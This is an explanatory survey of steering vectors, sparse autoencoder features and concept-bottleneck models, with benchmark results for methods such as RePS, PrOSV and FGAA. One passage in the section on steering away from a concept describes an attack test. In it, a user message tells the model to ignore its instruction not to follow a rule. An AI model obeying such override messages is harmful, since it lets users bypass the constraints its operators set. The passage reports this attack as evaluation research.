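Here x is the instruction, the yᵢ are the tokens of the example answer, and p_v is the steered model's probability. If the model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 4.6. If changing the vector raises the last probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 3.2.

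The steering strength used during training matters as much as the loss. AxBench also trained a plain vector with the strength fixed at 1. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that this vector scored 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 on Gemma-2-9B, far below the difference in means. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as AxBench, instead drew the strength at random from ten values between 2 and 20. With the same loss, the same kind of vector scored 0.663 on the 2B model and 0.788 on the 9B model.

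Their explanation is that a useful push has to be about as long as the residual stream, and a vector trained at strength 1 has to grow to that length by itself. They also tried 72 combinations of training settings for each method, so some of the gain probably comes from the search. Either way, anyone who saw only the 0.024 result would have concluded that the model couldn't be steered.

### A loss that compares two answers

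The next-token loss uses only answers that contain the concept. Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), the main method in the study by Wu and colleagues, also uses a plain answer to the same instruction. For example, one instruction in their data asks what a fixed asset is in finance, and the concept is biochemical compounds. The concept answer, y_c, compares a fixed asset to a protein structure, while the plain answer, y, only defines the term.

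During training, the method runs the model in two states. In one, it adds the vector at a random strength, which gives probabilities p_s. In the other, it removes from the residual stream whatever part points along the vector, which gives probabilities p_r. The loss combines a comparison from each state:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|y_c|) log p_s(y_c) − (1/|y|) log p_s(y)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p_r(y) − (1/|y_c|) log p_r(y_c)

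loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

|y| is the number of tokens in y, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the loss falls as either Δ rises. The weight β⁺ is the amount by which the unsteered model's log-probability for the plain answer exceeds its log-probability for the concept answer, or 1 if that is larger. β⁻ is the same with the answers swapped, and is usually 1.

Suppose the plain answer and the concept answer each have four tokens, and the unsteered model gives them log-probabilities of −4 and −12. Then β⁺ is 8. If steering changes the log-probabilities to −10 and −6, the averages per token are −2.5 and −1.5, and Δ⁺ = 8 × (−1.5) + 2.5 = −9.5. Raising the concept answer's average by 0.1 adds 0.8 to Δ⁺, while lowering the plain answer's average by 0.1 adds only 0.1.

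RePS therefore rewards several things that the next-token loss does not. Adding the vector has to make the plain answer less likely. Removing the vector's direction has to make the plain answer likely again and the concept answer unlikely, which trains the vector to suppress the concept as well as produce it. RePS also gives more weight to examples that the unsteered model would almost never write.

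The last of these may matter most. As written, β⁺ depends on the log-probability of the whole answer, so if a 100-token concept answer's log-probability is two units per token lower than the plain answer's, its weight is 200. The first half of the loss is then close to a heavily weighted next-token loss, and the plain answer has little influence. That would help explain why Wu and colleagues found that the two losses produce vectors pointing in similar directions, though they leave open why RePS does better.

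BiPO, an earlier preference loss, compares each answer's probability with its probability in the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model close to its normal behaviour. RePS is called "reference-free" because it leaves out this comparison. Wu and colleagues removed it because steering usually aims at answers the model wouldn't normally give. Vectors trained with BiPO scored only 0.17 to 0.22, so a preference loss isn't always better than subtracting averages.

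These are the AxBench scores for single vectors.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | – | – |
| Next-token loss, random strengths | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
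| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

RePS beats the next-token loss by 7% to 14% on the Gemma-2 models and by 1% and 3% on the Gemma-3 models. Repeated runs of one configuration differed by up to 0.05, so the Gemma-3 gains could be noise. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller because their more extensive search on the larger models had already helped every method.

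The single vector also beat more flexible edits in several settings. LoReFT, the best of the trained methods on AxBench, scored 0.757 with the RePS loss at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.651 on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 0.892 and 1.230 for the single vector. LoReFT did beat the single vector at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and the researchers lacked the resources to tune it on the 27B model. But the result weakens AxBench's earlier suggestion that adding one simple vector was the main problem.

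Results were similar for steering away from a concept. Without an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than RePS at every model size. The attack test used 20 checkable rules, such as including at least four hashtags. The prompt told the model not to follow a rule, and the user's message told it to ignore that instruction. Under this attack on Gemma-3-27B, the suppression score was 0.275 for prompting and 0.734 for the RePS vector. Prompting did worse under attack as the models got larger, probably because larger models also follow the attacker's instructions better.

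### Learning the strength and steering only the prompt

A fitted vector still needs a strength, and AxBench picks one from the scores of five answers at each setting, which is a noisy choice. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* repeated this selection for RePS on Gemma-2-9B with different random splits, and the score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906. Choosing the strength using the test answers raised the average from 0.877 to 1.022. The higher average is inflated because this method also rewards lucky answers, but part of the gap to prompting evidently comes from choosing the strength badly.

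They train the strength α together with the vector v, and the difficulty is keeping the two in balance. They start v with entries of about 1/√d and α at about √d, where d is the width of the residual stream, so each entry of αv starts around 1 at any width. For Gemma-2-2B, with d = 2,304, the entries of v start at about 0.02 and α at about 48. The learning rates follow the same proportions, so that training adjusts both α and v. The constants still need tuning, but only once for each layer of a model.

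With the next-token loss, joint training raised the score from 0.663 to 0.736 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.798 to 0.919 on Qwen2.5-32B. With a preference loss like the one in RePS, joint training made little difference on the Gemma models.

The larger change was to steer fewer tokens. Their prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV) is added to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt and to none of the generated tokens. The concept still affects the answer because later tokens attend to the altered ones. In one case study on Gemma-2-2B, a vector added at every token made three of the eight attention heads in the next layer almost stop attending to the instruction. The prompt-only vector left the attention pattern largely unchanged.

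The two kinds of vector for the same concept also point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.25, so the best direction depends on where the vector is added.

Here are the scores for the preference loss with joint training. The arithmetic columns give the percentage of correct answers on a short version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | AxBench: Gemma-2-2B | AxBench: Gemma-2-9B | AxBench: Qwen2.5-32B | Arithmetic: Gemma-2-2B | Arithmetic: Gemma-2-9B | Arithmetic: Qwen2.5-32B |
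|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector at every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Prompt-only vector | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

The vector added at every token does nearly as well as the prompt-only vector on AxBench, but it almost eliminates arithmetic accuracy in all three models. Part of this drop comes from strict marking, because many of the concepts concern code, and a steered answer that wrote correct Python code without working out the number counted as wrong. But prompting with the same concepts, marked by the same rule, reduced accuracy far less. A method can therefore score high on AxBench and still severely damage a model's other abilities.

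The choice of loss affects this damage too. On Gemma-2-9B, switching the every-token vector from the next-token loss to the preference loss raised its AxBench score from 0.821 to 0.886, but lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 54.2% to 41.3%. The unsteered model scored 74.0% on that test.

Halving the strength of the every-token vector restored Qwen2.5-32B's arithmetic score to 77.6%, but when the user's request told the model to avoid the concept, the vector's score fell from 0.93 to 0.14. On the same test, prompting scored 0.13 and the prompt-only vector scored 0.78. The prompt-only vector also kept arithmetic at 79.2%, so of these options it comes closest to combining robustness with limited damage, at least in this model.

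### A network that writes the vector

All of these methods train a new vector for each concept. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network to produce vectors from descriptions such as "output using C/C++ programming syntax". The second network is a copy of the steered model with some of its later layers removed. It reads the description, and a small output module turns its final state into a steering vector. To train the second network, the researchers added this vector at layer 20 of the steered model, computed the next-token loss on an example answer, and updated only the second network.

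The second network trained on about 16,000 concepts with 72 instructions each, or more than a million examples. On Gemma-2-9B, a version that read only the concept's description scored 0.751 on concepts from its training set, lower than RePS at the same layer. When the second network could also read the original model's activations on the user's request, the score rose to 1.091, slightly above prompting's 1.075. This version can produce a different vector for each request, so the gain fits the evidence that a fixed vector often points the wrong way for some inputs.

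The best version scored 0.934 on Gemma-2-9B for concepts it was not trained on, which is below prompting (1.091) but above ReFT-r1's score on concepts it was trained for. The score on new concepts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts, so each further gain of the same size needs several times as much data.

This may not count as fitting a steering vector, because the second network is a large language model that reads an instruction and the user's request, much as a prompted model does. When Sun and colleagues started it from random weights instead of a copy of Gemma-2-2B, its score on a small test fell from 0.733 to 0.601. They didn't measure the effect on other abilities.

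### Finding a direction with a classifier

Beaglehole and colleagues use a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which learns to distinguish activations that contain the concept from those that don't, then finds the direction that this classification depends on most. The fitting does not use the model's answers.

The method starts with as few as 64 prompts, each labelled 1 or 0 for the concept, and takes each prompt's activation at a given layer. It then repeats two steps.

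The first step is a kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new activation from its similarity to the labelled ones. The similarity between activations x and z is

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / b)

Here b sets how fast similarity fades with distance, and M is a d-by-d matrix that determines how much each direction counts. At the start, M weights all directions equally.

The second step updates M. For each activation, the method computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation would change the prediction most. It multiplies every pair of entries in each gradient to form a d-by-d matrix (the outer product), and averages these matrices to get the new M. It then reruns the regression with a similarity that gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction.

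After a few rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which predictions change most. For example, if d = 2 and the gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average of the two tables has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the direction the gradients share. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so someone has to determine whether adding or subtracting the vector strengthens the concept.

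The classifier's advantage over a linear probe is that it can separate activations with a curved boundary. Beaglehole and colleagues can also fit it to graded labels, such as product review ratings, and add several concepts' vectors together.

### Which token to read

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that the choice of which token to read activations from had a large effect. To collect activations, researchers write several hundred prompts about general statements (400 in this study) and put a phrase such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" in front of half of them. They then read the activations at one token in each prompt. Earlier work used the same token at every layer, near the end of the fixed text that closes every chat prompt.

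On Llama-3.1-8B, that text has four usable tokens. About 75% of fears were steerable with the first token, but only 10% were with the third, which earlier work had used. For moods, 73% were steerable with the first token and 99% with the third. Averaged over the five classes in the 512-concept benchmark, the share of steerable concepts was 61%, 27%, 49% and 40% for the four tokens.

Their method picks the token at each layer that attends most to the added phrase. This alone raised the average from 49% to 78%. The method also replaces the labels of 1 with how strongly the token attends to the phrase in each prompt, because the phrase affects some prompts much more than others. With these labels, and layers ranked by the same kind of attention score, about 95% of the concepts were steerable.

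The claim that the number of steerable concepts nearly doubled is right in comparison with the earlier method, but the best of the four fixed tokens had already reached 61%. The success rate also seems to count only whether the answer shows the concept, so steering toward some of the newly steerable concepts could damage the text. Even so, hundreds of concepts that had looked impossible to steer in this model became steerable with just a better way of fitting the vector.

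In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steer individual coordinates rather than a whole activation vector. They count how often each coordinate is higher for good answers than for matched bad ones, then scale only the most consistent coordinates, at most 100. In one attention head of Llama-2-7B, steering a single coordinate raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, while steering the whole head raised it to 73.7%. That coordinate was the best of about 32 they tried, so its small lead over the whole head may be luck.

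### Data needs and the remaining gap

On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the prompt-only vector closes about three-quarters of the gap between the difference-in-means vector and prompting. The table compares the methods on that model and layer.

| Method | Data for each new concept | Score as a share of prompting's |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 144 examples, half with the concept | 30% |
| ReFT-r1 | The same 144 examples | 59% |
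| RePS | 72 instructions, each with two answers | 83% |
| PrOSV with preference loss | The same 72 pairs | 84% |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | A description, after training on 16,000 other concepts | 86% |
| RFM | 64 to 400 labelled prompts | Not measured on AxBench |

These data needs are modest because another language model writes the examples. Training RePS takes five to eight minutes per concept. More data might still help, since PrOSV's score on Gemma-2-2B was 0.438 with three examples and kept rising up to 72 examples, the largest number tested.

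Part of the remaining gap may come from the benchmark. AxBench took the training instructions for mathematical concepts from mathematics datasets but tested every concept on general requests. This mismatch handicaps any method that learns from the examples but doesn't affect prompting. Wu and colleagues replaced the mathematics instructions when they trained on the Gemma-3 models.

Other failures look harder to fix. Scores vary more across concepts for fitted vectors than for prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, PrOSV with the next-token loss scored zero for end-of-comment markers in code and for underscores in variable names, narrow targets that steering usually handles badly. Wu and colleagues also tried learning a separate strength for each token, varying the strength during an answer, and having a language model write new training examples aimed at the failures, but these gave slight improvements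 at best.

### When method and size change together

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* concludes that prompting stops improving at Gemma-2-9B, while trained vectors still gain from larger models. Its AxBench scores support this. From Gemma-2-9B to Qwen2.5-32B, prompting went from 1.075 to 1.060, while the prompt-only vector trained with the preference loss rose from 0.905 to 1.102.

The evidence for a plateau is thin. The two models come from different developers, and the researchers tested 500 concepts on one and 100 on the other. The vector's lead over prompting on the larger model is about one standard error, given how much scores vary between concepts. In the same researchers' steering tests on the arithmetic problems, prompting's score rose from 1.33 to 1.47 between the same two models, well above the prompt-only vector's 1.08. Prompting's score also rose slightly between Gemma-3-12B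 and Gemma-3-27B, from 1.486 to 1.547.

How much steering vectors gain from a larger model depends heavily on the method. A vector added at every token and trained with the next-token loss at random strengths scored 0.788 and 0.798 on the same two models, so anyone using only that method would have reported that size makes no difference. Prompt-only steering may need a capable model to carry a brief change through a long text. On the arithmetic problems, whose prompts run to about 1,000 tokens, this method expressed concepts worse than the every-token vector in both Gemma models and about as well in Qwen2.5-32B.

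The RePS results cover more model sizes but don't isolate the effect of size either. RePS's score rose from 0.892 on Gemma-2-9B to 1.230 on Gemma-3-12B, but the model generation also changed, answers were up to six times as long, the training data was cleaner and the search for the best layer was wider. These conditions match for the two Gemma-3 models. From the smaller to the larger, RePS gained 0.039 and prompting gained 0.061, both close to the variation between repeated runs. RePS reached 83% of prompting's score on the smaller model and 82% on the larger, so the extra parameters didn't narrow the gap.

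The token results raise a similar problem for the claim that newer and larger models are more steerable. If Beaglehole and colleagues read every vector from one fixed token, some of the differences between models could reflect how well that token suits each model's chat format. The best choice of layers to steer also differs between models. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that steering every layer worked best in Llama-3.1-8B, while in Llama-3.3-70B steering about half the layers worked about as well as steering nearly all of them.

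## Larger dictionaries of internal features

All the vectors compared so far start from examples or a description of a chosen concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of features without labels, and people then search it for the concept they want. Making this dictionary larger is another way to scale up.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE takes a residual-stream vector h and rebuilds it as a sum of directions:

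ĥ = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N

Here b is a constant vector, and each w_i is a unit vector, one feature in the dictionary. The number f_i is how active that feature is. The SAE computes it as a weighted sum of the entries of h, with negative results set to zero. N is usually many times larger than the width d. Training minimises this loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

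The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to describe each state with a few features. Without it, the SAE could use thousands of features to reconstruct every state, and none of them would need to match anything a person would recognise.

One way to steer with a feature is to add a multiple of w_i to h, as with any steering vector. Another is to clamp the feature, which means holding f_i at a chosen value c by adding (c − f_i)w_i. With c = 10, the added vector has length 10 where f_i is 0 and length 8 where f_i is 2.

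A larger dictionary should contain features for rarer and narrower concepts. A small one might only have a feature for tourist attractions when the user wants one particular bridge. But an SAE only describes directions that the model already uses, so a larger dictionary can at best find the directions of the model's concepts more accurately, and can't make those concepts overlap less.

### The large dictionaries of 2024

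In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the three SAEs, respectively, 2%, 35% and 65% of features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This left about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features.

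When the researchers steered the model by clamping a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activity, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for errors in code made it invent an error message for a correct program, and clamping one for addition made it report the product of 1 and 2 as 3. The researchers picked these cases for illustration and didn't measure how often such steering works or what it damages. The code-error and addition features came from the smallest dictionary, so these examples aren't evidence that steering improved with dictionary size.

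Larger dictionaries did cover more concepts. Templeton and colleagues report a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it. This is expected, because a feature lowers the loss only on tokens where its concept appears, so the loss is lowest when a dictionary's N features represent the N most common concepts. If the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i, a concept ten times rarer needs a dictionary ten times larger. On that assumption, the 34-million dictionary covers concepts about 11 times rarer than the 1-million one does, rather than 34 times, because only live features count. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

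Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a 16-million-feature SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They dropped the activity penalty and instead kept only the k most active features on each token. With this and other changes, only 7% of the features were dead. They also fitted a formula for the share of the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained:

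unexplained share = e^(−0.50) · k^0.26 · N^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + e^(−1.32) · k^(−0.085)

With k = 32, this gives about 36% for 1 million features and 30% for 16 million. The second term doesn't depend on N and sets a floor of about 20%. Halving the part above the floor takes roughly 70 times as many features. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activation may be unstructured noise, which no dictionary could compress.

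Replacing GPT-4's real activations with the 16-million-feature reconstruction made its predictions about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced their error less than it did for smaller models. Scaling up a language model therefore makes an equally accurate dictionary harder to build.

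The study didn't test steering, but lists it as an application to explore. Its nearest measurement is the effect of removing one feature from GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller model. The change in next-token scores was concentrated on the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the vocabulary, compared with 60% when the researchers removed one coordinate of the residual stream. The effects were generally more concentrated with larger dictionaries.

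Both language models are long out of date. Later work on steering with SAEs has mostly focused on which feature to use and how to turn it into a vector.

### Why size alone disappoints

Training rewards an SAE for accurate, sparse reconstruction, not for finding the concepts a person would want to control. In the extreme case Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every state with a single feature because it would have one for every direction, but it would reveal nothing about how the model works.

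A small example shows why ordinary dictionaries add specialized features as they grow. Suppose the state has two coordinates (d = 2), the first for bridges and the second for San Francisco, and text about the Golden Gate Bridge gives the state (3, 4). A dictionary with a feature along each axis rebuilds this state with activities of 3 and 4, for a sparsity penalty of 7λ. A dedicated feature along (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it with an activity of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. A dictionary with room to spare will therefore add the dedicated feature if such text is common enough. When several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace a general feature from a smaller one, researchers call it feature splitting.

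The general feature also stops activating on cases that the specific one covers, which is known as feature absorption. In the example, the bridge feature now activates on other bridges but not on the Golden Gate, because the dedicated feature already accounts for that state. Clamping the bridge feature to zero to stop the model from discussing bridges would change nothing on Golden Gate text, because the feature is already at zero there, even though the state still has 3 units of "bridge" in it.

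Feature splitting could help with narrow targets, which fixed steering vectors handle badly, because a narrow feature is closer to what the user asked for. But a broad concept may be spread across many features, so steering with one of them would cover only part of it.

An SAE can keep lowering its error by using more and more features to cover one common concept that varies continuously. In a simulation of this problem, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only about 3 million distinct concepts.

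Features also don't reliably carry over from a small dictionary to a large one. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, takes 22 safety-related features from the 1-million-feature dictionary and finds related features for only 7 of them in the 34-million-feature one. The count depends on one reader's judgement of what is related, and probably on which features Anthropic chose to list, so the true overlap could be much higher.

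### A feature that detects a concept may not produce it

On AxBench, steering with single SAE features scored 0.165, lower than even the difference in means. The benchmark took its concepts from the SAEs' labels, so the low score can't be due to concepts missing from the dictionary, and it isn't clear that a larger one would have raised it.

The labels may explain part of it. Another language model writes them from the texts that activate each feature, and Wu and colleagues say the labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. To check this, they ignored the labels and used the training examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157.

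*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) offers an explanation, based on the same Gemma 2 models and their publicly released SAEs. It applies the model's final scoring step directly to each feature's direction to find the tokens that the direction promotes, then gives the feature two scores. The input score measures whether those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures whether they match what the model writes when steered with the feature. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores did poorly even when they looked relevant to the concept. The result resembles Billa's finding that a concept can be easy to read from a layer without being aligned with the output.

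*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing several features at once. Researchers usually rank features by how closely their activity tracks the target behaviour and steer with the top few, but these were not the best set on the tasks tested. Features whose directions were close to a linear probe's direction steered about as well as the top-ranked ones, which suggests that the ranking misses some useful features when a concept is split across several.

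In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the crowding of other features' directions around a feature partly predicted how hard they had to push it to get a fixed effect, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.546. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted whether a feature could be steered at all, but not how strong a push the steerable features needed. A larger dictionary packs more directions into the same space, so its size might affect the strength required, but a correlation across features doesn't establish that.

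### Tuning one feature

Golden Gate Claude, a public demo that Anthropic ran for a day in 2024, is hard to reconcile with AxBench's low scores. An attempt to repeat it with the Eiffel Tower in Llama-3.1-8B may partly explain the discrepancy. The experimenter found a single clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32, tried it at a range of strengths, and scored the results on AxBench's three measures with a different judge.

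The push worked best at about half the length of a typical activation at that layer, or twice the feature's highest observed activity. Anthropic had used five to ten times the highest activity, which would have made this model produce repetitive nonsense. The useful range was narrow and varied by prompt. At a strength of 8, the model claimed to be a large metal structure when asked who it was, but its business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the tower appeared in its business ideas, but it answered the identity question with gibberish.

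At the best strength, the average score over 400 prompts was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower. Clamping the feature produced the concept more often than adding the vector, without harming fluency. Lowering the randomness of the output and penalising repeated words also helped. But steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers, with strengths chosen by an automated search, was only marginally better than steering one.

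The 0.44 isn't comparable with AxBench's 0.165, because the model, the judge and the SAEs all differ, and this experiment tested only one concept, which had an obvious feature. AxBench already tuned the strength for each concept, so careful tuning alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Steering eight features at once helped little, which seems to conflict with the idea that the fragments of a split feature need to be steered together, though the experimenter suspects that these eight were redundant copies rather than complementary parts.

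### The same dictionary with a better objective

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest evidence on whether dictionary size is the bottleneck, because all its SAE methods share one dictionary of 16,384 features per model. The researchers steered layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards nine targets, such as anger, London and weddings.

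Their method, feature-guided activation additions (FGAA), starts with examples that show the target and examples that don't. It runs both sets through the SAE and subtracts each feature's average activity on the second set from its average on the first. This is a difference in means, computed on features instead of raw activations. FGAA then discards features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and those that respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text. It keeps the remaining features with the largest positive differences, between one and eight in the main experiments.

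The last step is to find a vector that will raise those features. The researchers use an existing linear model of what steering does:

y = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector, and y lists the predicted change in each of the 16,384 features. If t is the list of target features, their predicted change is x · (Mt) plus a constant, so for a given length, a steering vector along Mt gives the largest predicted increase. FGAA subtracts the direction of Mb from the direction of Mt to offset the changes the linear model predicts regardless of the steering vector's direction.

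SAE-targeted steering is a simpler variant that uses the same linear model with one hand-picked feature as the target. The researchers had each method complete the words "I think" 100 times per target, in 33 tokens each. GPT-4o-mini rated each text for the target behaviour and for coherence, and the score is the product of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | How it builds the vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
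|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE feature | The feature's own direction | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Difference in means | Raw activations | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-targeted steering | The vector predicted to raise that same feature | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | The vector predicted to raise several selected features | 0.470 | 0.398 |

In both models, about two-thirds of FGAA's gain over adding a single feature's direction comes from building the vector differently for the same target feature. The rest comes from selecting several features automatically. For London in the smaller model, the feature's own direction scored 0.004, while the vector built to target that feature scored 0.557. The dictionary already contained a usable London feature, but adding its direction worked very poorly for bringing London into the text.

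The experiment is small, and its setting is easier than AxBench's because there is no instruction to follow. The researchers chose the number of features for each target using the same nine targets they report results on, which favours FGAA. FGAA was best on eight of the nine in the 2B model but only four in the 9B model, where the plain difference in means was best on anger, conspiracy theories and evangelical Christianity.

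FGAA doesn't remove the trade-off between steering strength and side effects either. In Gemma-2-2B, scores on general knowledge tests stayed close to normal up to a strength of about 50, then fell sharply for every method. The best strength for the "love" target was 80, so the most successful steering probably weakened the model's other abilities.

These improvements came from choosing features by their effect on the output and optimising the vector for its effect, without a larger dictionary. Larger dictionaries may still help, because the nine targets were common concepts that a small dictionary should already contain. Soo and colleagues leave the effect of dictionary size to future work. Testing it would mean fitting dictionaries of several sizes to the same layer, selecting features and building vectors in the same way for each, and steering towards concepts that range from common to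 rare. If larger dictionaries helped only with rare concepts, their benefit would be covering more concepts, and precision would still depend on the objective used to optimise the vector.

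## Training a model with a layer of named concepts

Developers can choose concepts before training and make the model use them while it learns, instead of searching a finished model for concepts, as researchers do with an SAE. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, did this with Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts. Madsen and colleagues describe training it on 1.35 trillion tokens.

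The idea goes back to concept bottleneck models. In 2020, Koh and colleagues built classifiers that first predict human-labelled concepts and then predict the answer from them, so a person can correct a wrong concept and see the answer change. Other researchers later extended the approach to generative models. Backpack language models, from 2023, are a related design that gives each word several sense vectors instead of named concepts. All of these models were much smaller than Steerling-8B and had far fewer concepts.

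### Where the concepts come from

The concept list comes from the training text. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had an open 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral-Small-3.1, write 10 to 15 descriptive tags for each. This produced about 14 million distinct tags. They grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones, and had Mistral name the rest. Merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts, such as tenant-landlord law or infant feeding. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text with these concepts.

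The labels are approximate. The Mistral model rated them on chunks that the smaller model hadn't trained on, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. The concept names look sound. Eight people rated how well different names fitted the words most typical of a concept, without knowing who wrote the names. Automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and human-written ones 3.50, though this test covered only 34 concepts.

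Nearly all of the 33,732 concept labels are topics, and only about 80 describe tone. Ordinary steering already controls broad tones about as well as prompting does, so a module with so many narrow topics would be most useful if it improved control over narrow targets.

### Inside the concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts from a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. The concept module also works in ordinary left-to-right models, and Madsen and colleagues trained small models of both kinds.

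The module sits between the last transformer layer and the step that scores the next token. It takes the final state h, and a small network gives each named concept an activation k_i between 0 and 1. Each concept also has its own learned vector, K_i, and the module adds up the active ones:

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + k_nK_n

A second network does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels and are there to cover whatever the named ones miss. Their sum is û. The residual, ε, is the part of h that neither sum accounts for. The state that goes on to the scoring step is

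h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Scoring is a dot product with the token's vector W_y, so each token's score splits into the same parts:

score of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The first term splits further into k_i(K_i · W_y) for each named concept, which is that concept's exact contribution to the score.

Exactness is easy to get, however, because ε is defined as whatever is left over. Any set of vectors, including an SAE's dictionary, would give an equally exact split. The named concepts could all be close to zero, with the residual making up nearly all of h. Most of Madsen and colleagues' training method is meant to prevent this.

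Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a sentence-completion test levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual, so they kept the residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier description of the design, had reported almost no loss of performance using only the named and discovered parts.

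### Removing one concept from a score

Take the earlier vocabulary of two words, "Eiffel" with the vector (1, 0, 1) and "bridge" with the vector (−1, 2, 0). Suppose that h = (2, 2.5, 3), and that the concept Paris has the vector (2, 1, 2) and an activation of 0.5. The module might split h like this:

| Part of h | Vector | Adds to "Eiffel" | Adds to "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (0.5 × its vector) | (1, 0.5, 1) | 2 | 0 |
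| Discovered concepts | (1, 1.5, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Residual | (0, 0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | (2, 2.5, 3) | 5 | 3 |

Setting the Paris activation to zero lowers the score of "Eiffel" by 2 and leaves the score of "bridge" unchanged. Both now score 3, and the probability of "Eiffel" falls from about 88% to 50%. Anyone can calculate this from the table without running the model again.

"Eiffel" still gets 3 points from the other parts. If some of the discovered concepts also respond to Paris, switching off the named concept removes only part of the model's information about the topic.

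Removing a concept can also make unrelated words more likely. If the vocabulary included "code", with the vector (−1, 0, 0), Paris would contribute −1 to its score, and removing Paris would raise that score by 1. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing in Steerling-8B, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore subtract only the positive contributions, which would leave the score for "code" unchanged, and combine this with a push away from the concept in earlier layers.

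### The losses that make the concepts matter

The model trains on the sum of four losses. One is the usual loss for predicting missing text, computed from h̄.

The concept loss teaches the module to recognise the labelled concepts. Because the labels say only that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk, the module's activations have to be combined into one probability for the chunk:

probability that the concept appears = 1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2) …

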